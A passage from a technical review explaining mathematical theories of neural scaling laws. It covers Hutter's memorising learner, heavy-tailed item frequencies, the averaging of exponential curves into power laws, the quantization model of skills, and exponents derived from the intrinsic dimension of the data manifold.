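Each term of the sum is exponential in n because every further sample reduces it by the same fraction, p_k. The exponential is the probability, over many possible runs, that the item has not yet appeared. In a single run, the learner goes from not knowing the item to knowing it perfectly when it first appears.

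If there are only m items and all are equally likely, the terms are identical and the average is exponential too:

x(n) = (1 − 1/m)^n ≈ e^(−n/m)

The result changes if the frequencies have a heavy tail. Let p_k be proportional to k^−(1+s), where s is a positive number. After n samples, the learner has probably met the items with p_k above 1/n and probably missed those with p_k below it. The boundary lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/(1+s)). The items beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^−s, and inserting the boundary rank gives

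x(n) ∝ n^(−s/(1+s)), so β = s/(1+s)

Hutter derived the same exponent by replacing the sum with an integral, which also gives the coefficient.

For example, if p_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They add up to 1 and fall as k^−2 for large k, so s = 1 and β = 1/2. The error is close to 0.886/√n. The table compares it with the error for 41 equally likely items. The two errors are about the same after 100 samples.

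| Samples n | Error, 41 equally likely items | Error, p_k = 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 0.0072 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 0.000051 | 0.044 |
| 800 | 0.0000000026 | 0.031 |

Doubling the data squares the error in the middle column and multiplies it by 0.71 in the last.

### Which frequencies give which exponents

The formula β = s/(1+s) covers every exponent between 0 and 1. For the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, the probabilities must fall as k^−1.59, and for an exponent of 0.1, as k^−1.11. Thinner tails do not raise β above 1. Even if the probabilities fall exponentially with k, the error falls only as 1/n. Hutter showed that as long as infinitely many items have positive probability, the error is at least of order 1/n at infinitely many values of n. In this weak sense the model almost always yields a power law, but usually one much steeper than those of real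 networks.

Word frequencies fall too slowly with rank to give a power law. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to s = 0 and β = 0. The sum of 1/k over an endless list is infinite, so the list must be finite. With 50,000 words and frequencies exactly proportional to 1/k, the error falls logarithmically, from about 0.51 after 1,000 samples to 0.31 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by about 0.2 until the rare words start to run out.

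Hutter also computed the learning curve for a real text, the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing file compression. More than half of the distinct words appear only once. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at moderate n, but later the error fell faster. This has to happen with a finite list, because eventually only the rarest words are left to learn and the error falls exponentially at their rate. If this mechanism explains how language models scale, the items must be something other than words, such as skills.

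### What one sample contributes

For the memorising learner, a sample of item k lowers the error by exactly p_k if the item is new and leaves it unchanged if the item is already in the table. After n samples, the next one lowers the error by Σ p_k²·(1 − p_k)^n on average. Dividing this by the current error x(n) gives the fraction of the error that one sample removes. This fraction is the average of p_k, with each item weighted by its share of the current error.

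If all items are equally likely, the average probability is always 1/m and the curve is exponential. With a heavy tail, the learner learns the frequent items early, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Their average probability after n samples is β/n. The rate rule of Goyal and colleagues contains the same fraction without an explanation. Here the fraction arises because the sample count measures how rare the remaining items are. In the example with β = 1/2, after 10,000 samples the next one removes 1/20,000 of the remaining error. About half of the error at that point comes from items with probabilities between 1/(10n) and 1/n, about a third from rarer items and about a sixth from more common ones.

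The waiting time for an item has a mean of 1/p_k and a standard deviation almost as large, so in two runs on independently drawn data, the times at which the learner learns the same rare item differ by more than a factor of two about two-thirds of the time. This prediction fits poorly with the single-token measurements by Wang and colleagues, who found that a token's loss dropped at nearly the same point whatever the random seed. If the seeds also changed the order of the data, learning such a token must depend on many samples, whose random variation averages out, rather than on a single first encounter.

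The exponential decline of each term also depends on the labels being certain. In text, the same context can have several continuations, so the learner has to estimate probabilities for each item, and these estimates improve only gradually. Hutter extended the model to noisy labels with two classes and squared loss. The loss then consists of a floor due to noise, an estimation term proportional to 1/n, and the same n^−β term as before. With finitely many items, the excess loss now falls as 1/n rather than exponentially, which is the behaviour that Kaplan and colleagues built into their formula for a model of fixed size. With a heavy tail, the n^−β term falls more slowly than 1/n and dominates, so the exponent is the same as without noise.

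### Imperfect learning and forgetting

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, uses the same sum in a general model of experience meant to apply to animals, workers and neural networks. The model defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has mastered and not forgotten. If the learner masters every situation after one encounter and never forgets it, the error is the same as Hutter's. Equal frequencies again give an exponential curve, and power-law frequencies give a power law with β = s/(1+s). Novikov argues that a learning curve therefore reflects mainly the environment and only secondarily the learner.

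In a more general version, an encounter with an unmastered item leads to mastery with probability w, and an encounter with a mastered item erases it with probability u. The level of learning after n samples is

w/(w + u) · [1 − Σ p_k·(1 − p_k·(w + u))^n]

The factor w + u changes every item's learning speed by the same proportion, so the exponent stays the same. But because the learner forgets, the error approaches u/(w + u) instead of zero, even when the data contain no noise. This floor is about 9% if w = 0.5 and u = 0.05.

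In this version, an encounter with an item can erase only that item. Novikov's equations also allow every sample to erase any mastered item with a small probability u. Items that come up much less often than they are erased then remain mostly unknown, and the power law ends after about 1/u samples. With w = 1, u = 10⁻⁶ and the frequencies from the earlier numerical example, the error levels off at about 0.16%.

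Imperfect mastery without forgetting also leads to a rule for repeated data. Suppose that a training set contains U samples, and the learner sees each one R + 1 times. If the learner has not mastered an item by other means, all presentations of one sample together lead to mastery with probability

1 − (1 − w)^(R+1) = w·(1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^R), with δ = 1 − w

A single fresh sample leads the learner to master its item with probability w. For items with small p_k, a set of U samples repeated R times is therefore worth U·(1 + δ + … + δ^R) fresh samples, where δ = 1 − w. Repeats lose value because the learner may already have mastered the item. This is exactly the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Their fitted loss of about 6% per repetition would mean that roughly one presentation in sixteen leads to mastery.

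The derivation gives the formula a meaning, but it still implies that the order of the repeats makes no difference and that repetition can never do harm. The measurements of Chai and Xiong contradict both implications.

Novikov's model can also produce a power law without a heavy tail. If all items are equally likely but the probability of mastery falls in proportion to x^a, where x is the current error and a is a positive constant, the error declines at a rate proportional to x^(1+a). This is the rule without a clock from the previous section, with β = 1/a, and its steep dependence on the error remains unexplained. As Novikov stresses, a power-law curve alone is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

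Both models leave out generalisation. In Novikov's, an item is either mastered or not, so learning one item neither helps nor hinders learning another. Hutter calls the memorising learner totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, but maintains that it captures a true reason for the scaling with data. A neural network rarely receives exactly the same input twice, and it often answers correctly on new inputs. The analysis would still apply if one could divide all inputs in advance into cells where one labelled sample determines the correct answer for every input in the cell. Hutter considers it more plausible that the division changes as the data grow, which would change the exponent.

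### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

The frequencies p_k are hard to observe in training because nobody knows what the items are, but they have a measurable counterpart when a trained model tries the same problem many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts by Pythia language models at 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. A problem counts as solved after t attempts if at least one succeeded.

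The experiment varies the number of attempts without training the model. The weights stay fixed, so the model learns nothing from a failed attempt. As with the memorising learner, though, the experiment involves averaging over items with different rates.

If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then t independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^t. The failure rate on each problem should therefore fall exponentially as t grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for individual problems but found a power law for the benchmark as a whole. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when failures are rare.

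The simplest case to calculate is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after t attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^t over all p from 0 to 1, which equals

1/(t + 1)

10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem instead had a success rate of 1/2, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

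The slow decline is due entirely to the problems with success rates close to zero. If the rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 instead, the curve looks similar to the power law at first but then falls exponentially. After 99 attempts, 0.37% of the problems remain unsolved. After 999 attempts, the share is about 4 in 100 million, because even the hardest problems have almost all been solved by then.

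Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate falls as t^−c for large t if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(c−1) as p approaches zero. The "only if" half needs mild assumptions about how regular the density is. If the density near zero is A·p^(c−1), the average failure rate is approximately A·Γ(c)·t^−c for large t, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

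The reasoning is the same as for the memorising learner. After t attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/t. Their share is the integral of A·p^(c−1) from 0 to 1/t, which is (A/c)·t^−c. The uniform case has a constant density, so c = 1. Exponents below 1 require a density that grows without limit as p approaches zero. For example, if c = 0.3, about half of the problems with success rates below one in a thousand also have rates below one in ten thousand.

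Hutter's result is a special case of this condition. All problems in a benchmark have equal weight, whereas each item in the memorising learner's error is weighted by its frequency. With p_k proportional to k^−(1+s), the number of items with probabilities near p is proportional to p^(−1/(1+s) − 1). Multiplying by the weight p gives p^(−1/(1+s)). Matching this to p^(c−1) gives c = s/(1+s), the same exponent as before. In theories that replace items with directions of variation in the data, a condition of the same form applies to the spectrum.

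For the mathematics problems, the measured success rates were concentrated near zero in roughly the required way. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the rates and computed an exponent from it, which agreed closely with the exponent of a line fitted directly to the average curve. Both estimates use the same attempts, so their agreement supports the link between the distribution and the curve but doesn't explain the distribution itself. In simulations with known exponents, estimating the distribution first reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold.

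The part of the distribution that determines the exponent is also the hardest to measure. 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. With only 128 problems, the curve can also follow a power law only over an intermediate range of attempts. Eventually it must fall exponentially at the rate of the hardest problem, or level off if the model can't solve that problem at all.

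Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the rates have this distribution. One is that people who build benchmarks choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and the other is that researchers are more likely to take an interest in results that look like power laws. Neither applies directly to training on web text. They also suggest that the training loss may be a sum of many decreasing functions, in which the slowest power of compute eventually dominates. This assumes that the sum already contains a power law, so it doesn't explain where the power law comes from.

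### The averaging artefact in psychology

Psychologists found the same effect long before neural scaling laws. The time people need for a task, averaged over many people, falls roughly as a power of the amount of practice, and average recall falls roughly as a power of the time since learning. An average of exponential curves with different rates is not exponential and can look very much like a power law. These averages therefore don't show that each person follows a power law, though many researchers took them as evidence about the individual mind.

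Suppose one person forgets half of the remaining material each day and another forgets 5%. Their average recall drops by 27% on the first day. After ten days the fast forgetter remembers almost nothing, so the average drops by only 5% a day. Forgetting seems to have slowed down, although neither person's rate has changed.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives an exact version of this result. If each learner's error falls as e^(−μt) with practice time t, and the rates μ follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale v, the average over many learners is

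(1 + v·t)^−a

No other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve. However, rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum soon give a curve close to a power law with exponent 1, as do rates that follow the right half of a bell curve. In both cases the density at zero is positive and finite, as in the uniform benchmark. The gamma density is proportional to μ^(a−1) near zero, so it satisfies the condition of Schaeffer and colleagues.

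Averaging a small number of learning curves can mislead a researcher about their shape. In simulations with gamma-distributed rates and 20 learning episodes, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential once the average included more than a few learners. The same argument applies to items, so a single student learning vocabulary can show a power curve because some words are harder than others.

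Psychologists disagreed about how far this explains the human data. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites work from 2000 by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort that found exponential practice curves for individuals. The evidence on forgetting was more mixed. Psychologists who reanalysed memory experiments in the 1990s found cases in which the method of averaging determined which function fitted better. Others replied that individuals' forgetting curves also followed a power function more closely than an exponential. *Refining the Law of Practice* accepts that averaging had produced the power law of practice, but argues that an exponential is often wrong too, because improvement sometimes starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down again. It therefore proposes a law with an initial delay. The S-shaped curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to single tokens have a similar form.

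Psychologists treated the power law as an artefact because they were asking about individual learners. A developer planning a training run wants to know the average loss, which does follow a power law, whatever the individual curves look like. But the slope of the average is not the rule for each item. In the two-forgetters example, forgetting 5% a day describes only the slow forgetter, and forgetting 27% a day describes neither.

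### Three possible rates

A result from learning theory shows how much of the exponent must come from assumptions about the data. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) asked how fast the error can fall when all we know is that the correct labels follow some rule from a given class. The data distribution can be anything consistent with the class, but it stays fixed as n grows. For every class with at least three rules, either the best guaranteed rate is exponential, or it is 1/n, or no rate is guaranteed and the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

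In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, an older theory, a bound must hold for all distributions at once. The worst distribution may be different at each n, so the bound traces the upper edge of many learning curves. Bousquet and colleagues point out that each of these curves may fall exponentially even though the edge falls only as 1/n. Developers observe a single curve, since they keep the same data source and increase the amount of data.

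A finite class of rules can always achieve an exponential rate. If every wrong rule errs with probability at least ε, a given wrong rule agrees with all n samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that any wrong rule does so falls exponentially with n. For rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold, the best rate is 1/n if the threshold can be any real number, but exponential if it must be a natural number.

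The difference is how long one can keep asking yes-or-no questions to which both answers remain possible. With real thresholds, one can always ask about a point between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With natural numbers, the first "yes" leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the questions run out. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the rate is exponential exactly when no endless tree of such questions exists. If an endless tree exists in which each step asks about a larger group of inputs and every combination of answers remains possible, no rate can be guaranteed. Between these two cases, the rate is 1/n.

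The list does not include n^−0.1 or n^−0.37 as the best guaranteed rate of any class, though particular data can still produce such curves. The memorising learner faces the class of all possible labellings, for which no rate can be guaranteed, and the item frequencies p_k alone determine how fast its error falls. If the labels of different items are unrelated, no learner can do better than guess on a new item. With p_k proportional to k^−2, the error falls as n^−1/2. With p_k proportional to 1/(k·(ln k)²), it falls only as 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the amount of data. Both choices of frequencies are equally consistent with the class, but only the first gives a power law.

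The theorem covers rules with two possible answers and labels without noise. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends its three cases to any fixed number of answers, still without noise. Next-token prediction is noisy, so the result does not apply directly to language models.

It also describes the best possible learner, which a neural network may not be. Bousquet and colleagues give examples of classes that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some learners that fit all their training data perfectly improve arbitrarily slowly. A small exponent can therefore come from either a heavy tail in the data or a learner that uses its samples poorly.

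## Skills learned in order of how often they are needed

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud and colleagues, replaces the items of Hutter's memorising learner with skills and keeps the heavy-tailed frequencies. Unlike a memorised item, a skill also applies to inputs the learner has never seen. For example, text samples with no words in common can all teach a model to continue a numbered list. The quantization model therefore allows for generalisation, and it also predicts how the loss depends on the number of parameters.

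### From skill frequencies to exponents

Michaud and colleagues call the skills quanta and make three assumptions about them:

1. Prediction depends on a discrete set of skills. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first. More data or more parameters extend the list of learned skills without changing its order.
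3. The share of samples that need the k-th skill, p_k, is proportional to k^−(1+s), where s is a positive number.

In the simplest case, each sample needs exactly one skill, and lacking a skill raises the loss by the same amount on every sample that needs it. A network with the first q skills then has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

L − E ∝ Σ p_k (over k > q) ∝ q^−s

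How the loss scales depends on how q grows. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, q is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^−s. For data, suppose that a network learns a skill once its training set contains τ samples that need it. A set of n samples contains about n·p_k samples for skill k, so the last skill learned satisfies n·p_q = τ. Solving for q gives q ∝ (n/τ)^(1/(1+s)), and therefore

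L − E ∝ n^(−s/(1+s))

This is Hutter's data exponent, β = s/(1+s), and the memorising learner is the case τ = 1. Michaud and colleagues expect the same exponent for training steps in a single pass, because a skill needed by half as many samples should receive half the gradient signal and take twice as long to learn.

A larger τ would also explain why a token's loss drops at nearly the same point in every run, which the memorising learner could not explain. This is because the time of the 800th encounter with a rare item varies by only about 3.5% between runs.

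Under the model's per-sample rule, a training sample lowers the loss only on test items that need the same skill, and only by helping the count for that skill reach τ. A sample contributes nothing if the network already has its skill. The state of training is therefore a list of counts, one for each skill, rather than a single number such as n or the excess loss.

In one variation on these assumptions, a network without a skill predicts from the token's overall frequency. A missing skill then adds more loss per sample the rarer it is, and the formula gains a logarithmic term. Michaud and colleagues note that this term becomes negligible when q is very large. For s = 0.1, however, the local exponent is still only about 0.05 after a thousand skills and 0.06 after a million.

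The separate derivations for parameters and data also do not determine a joint law. If each resource sets a hard limit on q, the tighter limit alone determines the loss, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds a term for each resource. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds a joint formula in which both resources affect the loss through the number of learned skills. The formula counts only unique data, since repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

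### The predicted link between the two exponents

Because a single number s determines both exponents, the model predicts β = α/(1 + α), where α is the exponent for parameters and β is the exponent for data. β should therefore always be smaller than α. Published fits for language models can test this.

| Fit | α | Predicted β | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint formula | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
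| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

Michaud and colleagues observed that the published Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to the rule α = β, which other theories imply. The corrected exponents are closer to α = β. They also compared exponents from earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

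*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) concludes that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. This requires the number of learned skills to grow in proportion to training time, even though later skills are rarer. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

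One can rescue the prediction by letting rare skills differ from common ones. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, suppose that the k-th skill needs parameters in proportion to k^u and samples in proportion to k^v. The exponents become

α = s/(1 + u) and β = s/(1 + s + v)

The corrected Chinchilla values then fit with s = 0.58, u = 0.66 and v = 0, which would mean that the thousandth skill takes up about 95 times as many parameters as the first. But the fit now uses three adjustable numbers to match two exponents, so it no longer tests anything unless someone measures u or v separately.

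### Parity problems with known frequencies

To check that the mechanism can work in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a task in which they knew the skills and chose their frequencies. The task has 500 subtasks, each asking for the parity of a different set of three bits among 100 random ones. The parity is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, so any two of them predict the answer no better than chance. A separate part of the input indicates which subtask applies. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the assumed power law with s = 0.4.

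The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million samples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents for parameters and data were close to the predicted 0.4 and 0.29, but the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of 0.29. Rare subtasks took less extra time than expected, with learning times proportional to p_k^−0.81 instead of 1/p_k. That alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap is probably because the list of subtasks is finite, so the tail of unlearned subtasks runs out.

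When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of s, the curves still looked like power laws, but the exponents differed more from the theory's predictions. For small s, the data exponent was well above the prediction. They stopped each run when the loss on new samples was lowest, before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. If the ones it missed are counted too, the number learned grew with n roughly as predicted.

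Minniti and colleagues ran a similar test with 64 two-bit parity tasks. The loss on a typical task fell within a short interval, while the average loss fell over an interval 22.6 times as wide. More frequent tasks were generally learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In separate runs with varied frequencies, the parameter exponents were within 6% of the prediction and the data exponents within 27%, although the data exponents depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted.

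Together these experiments show that neural networks can produce a power law in this way. But they can't establish that language has the same structure, because partial knowledge doesn't improve performance on parity tasks.

### The dynamics of a single skill

The quantization model asserts that a network learns frequent skills first and learns each of them suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive both properties from gradient descent in a simplified network. Their model has the correct function for every skill built in and only has to learn how strongly to apply it. This strength is a product of two weights, as in a network with two layers. Write r for the strength as a fraction of its correct value. Under gradient descent on unlimited data, it grows as

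dr/dt = c·p_k·r·(1 − r)

where t is training time and c is a constant that is the same for all skills. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

r(t) = 1/(1 + (1/r_0 − 1)·e^(−c·p_k·t))

where r_0 is the strength at the start. Growth is slow at first because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both start near zero. With r_0 = 0.001, the strength then rises from 10% to 90% in less than a doubling of the training time. All skills follow the same curve, stretched in proportion to 1/p_k, so the frequent ones come first.

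Adding up the losses gives the same exponents as Michaud and colleagues, along with the constant factors and the conditions under which each law holds. Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for computation, which they measure as parameters multiplied by training time. The best use of a fixed computation budget is to train just long enough to learn the last skill that the model has room for. That takes time proportional to N^(1+s), so the computation is proportional to N^(2+s), and the excess loss is proportional to the computation raised to the power −s/(2 + s).

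Real networks must also discover the functions. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single parity task and fitted one constant each for time, data and network size. They then used the constants to predict when a network would learn each of five tasks. By these constants, the network needed about 800 samples and four hidden neurons per skill. The predictions matched the order and approximate timing, though the network took longer than predicted to perfect a skill. It also learned less than predicted from few samples of a rare skill, perhaps because it treated them as noise. In a small transformer, the times at which five skills began to appear followed the expected power of rank.

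The derivation depends on the skills not interacting. In the solvable model, each sample involves exactly one of the built-in functions, so learning one skill doesn't affect the others. The derivation also still assumes that the skills' frequencies follow a power law.

### How the loss on single tokens scales

For language, Michaud and colleagues' evidence comes from the losses they recorded for seven Pythia models on individual test tokens. The models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, and all were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. Michaud and colleagues left the largest model out of their power-law fit because its average loss was off the line.

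In the parity experiment, every subtask was either solved or unsolved, and the losses formed two separate groups. The Pythia models' losses on single tokens had no such gap, and most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). Michaud and colleagues inspected many individual curves by eye and judged that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in a single sharp drop, but they gave no counts of either kind. The seven models in this range differ in size by an average factor of 2.6 from one to the next, so the sharpness of a drop is uncertain by about the same factor.

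*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) explains the gradual curves by supposing that most tokens depend on several skills. It calls these tokens polygenic and those that depend on one skill monogenic, terms borrowed from genetics. If one skill indicates that the next word is an adjective and another that it concerns sport, each may reduce the loss by a fixed number of bits regardless of the other. The reductions then add up, and the total loss still follows a power law. But any falling curve can be written as a sum of small steps, so a gradual curve can't count against the hypothesis unless the skills can be identified separately. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which includes the quantization model as a limiting case, suggests instead that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

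*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents a method for looking for sudden improvements within a gradual loss curve. The method splits the change in each example's loss by the direction in which the weights moved. It then clusters examples that improved suddenly along the same direction, even if their total loss did not drop suddenly. Many of these clusters correspond to recognisable skills, which supports the idea of discrete learning but doesn't show how often predicting text requires each skill.

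The learning times that Wang and colleagues measured don't show this either. If the losses on individual tokens drop sharply and the average loss follows a power law, it follows almost directly that the learning times do too, whatever sets them. Wang and colleagues also used these times to give more weight to samples with many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch of training, which made the validation loss fall 11% faster. So the choice of samples can change the curve, but we would expect the same if difficulty rather than frequency set the learning times.

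### Searching for skills in the gradients

Testing the frequency assumption directly requires a list of skills and a count of the samples that use each. Michaud and colleagues tried to obtain such a list from the gradient of the loss on each token, which describes how to change the weights to improve that prediction. If two tokens rely on the same mechanism in the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens with the smallest Pythia model, measured the angle between every pair, and used the angles to group the tokens into clusters. They included only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, because there is no mechanism to find where the model predicts badly, and excluded tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text.

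Many of the 400 clusters were easy to interpret. One contained number sequences that the model had to continue, and another contained line breaks that keep text to a fixed width. Within most clusters, the model had to predict the same token each time, usually for the same reason.

Michaud and colleagues ranked the clusters by size. The parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the sizes should fall as the −1.08 power of rank, and they measured a power of −1.24. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity tasks, where the true power was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

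An uncertainty of 0.2 allows parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes the values found by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues. The result is compatible with the theory, but it would also have been compatible with almost any exponent measured for language models. The expected value is uncertain too, because the exponent nearly doubled when Barkeshli and colleagues refit it with a floor. That moves the expected power to about −1.16, which is closer to the measured power but still well within the uncertainty of 0.2.

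The smallest model already predicted all 10,000 of the selected tokens almost perfectly, so the clusters represent skills that are needed often. The method cannot find the rare skills that this model lacks, which are the ones that the scaling of larger models depends on.

### Word frequencies and limited capacity

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses word frequencies, which can be counted directly, to study limited capacity on its own. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. With V words in the vocabulary, a full table of predictions has V² entries. Enoch and Dohmatob instead represent each word by a fixed random list of W numbers and fit the best predictions this representation allows, with W·V adjustable weights. They measure how much the squared error exceeds that of the full table.

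With enough data, the excess, as a fraction of its value when the model has no capacity at all, is

Σ p_k·ν/(p_k + ν), where ν satisfies Σ p_k/(p_k + ν) = W

The number ν acts as a soft frequency threshold. The model represents words with frequencies well above ν almost perfectly and words with frequencies well below ν hardly at all, and ν falls as W grows. If the frequencies fall as k^−(1+s), with s above zero, the excess falls as W^−s. The quantization model has the same parameter exponent, but here every word is learned by degrees. A power law in the number of parameters is therefore not evidence that skills are discrete.

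Real word frequencies fall too slowly for this law. Enoch and Dohmatob measured powers of 0.935 in WikiText-2, a set of two million words from Wikipedia, and 0.944 in OpenWebText, which has two billion tokens of web text. For powers below 1, the theory predicts almost no improvement until W is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. When the power is exactly 1, the remaining fraction of the excess is ln(V/W)/ln V while W is much smaller than V. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this gives 0.64 at W = 50, 0.43 at W = 500 and 0.21 at W = 5,000. The local exponent rises from 0.14 to 0.43 over the same range, so the curve is not a power law.

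Enoch and Dohmatob fitted the model to samples of both texts with a range of vocabulary sizes and widths, and the measured excess closely matched the theory. The test confirms that word frequencies determine how such a model scales with its capacity. Hutter's analysis implied that single words cannot be the items behind the power law for data in language models, and the test confirms the same for parameters. Enoch and Dohmatob still think the cases at and below 1 match the laws of Kaplan and colleagues better, although neither case gives a constant exponent.

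### Prerequisites and the origin of the frequencies

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise the quantization model for treating skills as independent. They tested nine language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters at many points during training, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. A simple task might be to turn a verb into its "-ing" form, and a combination might be to do this and then write the result in capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and most combinations came after their components. The agreement between models disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured accuracy relative to each model's own best result.

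The quantization model predicts a common order, but the experiment doesn't show that frequency produces it. Minniti and colleagues propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on the skills the network already has. In one of their experiments, some parity tasks built on the answers to others. When both kinds were about equally common, the network learned the basic tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them directly, without the basic ones. A change in the data can therefore alter the order in which a network learns the same skills.

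Minniti and colleagues also suggest where the power law of frequencies might come from. Suppose that skills form levels, each built on the one before, and that each level has twice as many skills as the last, with each skill needed a third as often. The number of skills per level then grows exponentially with depth while the frequency of each skill falls exponentially, so frequency falls as a power of rank, with 1 + s = ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.58, which gives β = 0.37. The argument assumes a fixed relation between the two rates instead of assuming a power law, and in their scaling experiments they imposed that relation on the data.

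Researchers have recovered candidate skills from a small transformer that had learned to write out numbers in words. The skills it learned later were generally rarer, as the theory requires. They have not yet applied the method to ordinary text. If prerequisites matter there as well, a per-sample rule needs more than a count of how often each skill is needed, because the same sample may have no effect before the network has learned a simpler skill and a large effect afterwards.

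## Smooth functions and spectra

Hutter, like Michaud and colleagues, divides prediction into separate items or skills, and a model learns nothing about one from samples of another. An older idea from statistics instead assumes that similar inputs have similar correct answers. Every sample then also helps with the test items near it, so the error depends on how densely the samples fill the space of possible inputs.

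### From distance to exponent

Suppose a camera photographs one object from every angle and under light of every brightness. Each photograph consists of thousands of pixel values, but these depend on only three numbers, two for the angle and one for the brightness. The photographs therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface inside a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers call such a surface a data manifold and the number of its dimensions, d, the intrinsic dimension of the data.

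If n samples are spread evenly over the surface, each is surrounded by a region with 1/n of the volume. The width of that region is proportional to n^(−1/d), so the distance h from a test item to its nearest sample shrinks at the same rate. Halving h takes 2^d times as many samples.

How much this reduces the loss depends on the learner:

- A learner that copies the answer of the nearest sample makes an error proportional to h, provided that the correct answer changes at a limited rate. The squared error is proportional to h², or n^(−2/d).
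- A learner that fits straight pieces between the samples also gets the local slope right. The remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to h², so the squared error is proportional to h⁴, or n^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy loss gives the same exponents as squared error because, near the true probabilities, the excess loss grows as the square of the error in the probabilities.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) applied this argument to the number of parameters. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so they compute functions made of straight pieces. If N parameters allow about N independent pieces, the excess loss falls as N^(−4/d). *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data by using the distance to the nearest sample.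 The theory therefore predicts α = β = 4/d, which fits the corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 better than the quantization model does.

The predicted exponent is 0.36 for d = 11 and 0.1 for d = 40. Halving the excess loss takes 6.7 times as much data in 11 dimensions and 1,024 times as much in 40. Halving the distance between samples takes 2,048 times as much data in 11 dimensions and about a trillion times as much in 40.

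Sharma and Kaplan see these enormous factors as the reason scaling laws hold over so many orders of magnitude. The loss should change smoothly while the distance shrinks by a factor of two or so, and in high dimensions even this small change spans a vast range of model sizes. But the same factors also cast doubt on the derivation, which assumes that the pieces are small. A trillion samples in a 40-dimensional cube are still about half the cube's width apart, and the correct answer need not be close to a straight line over that distance.

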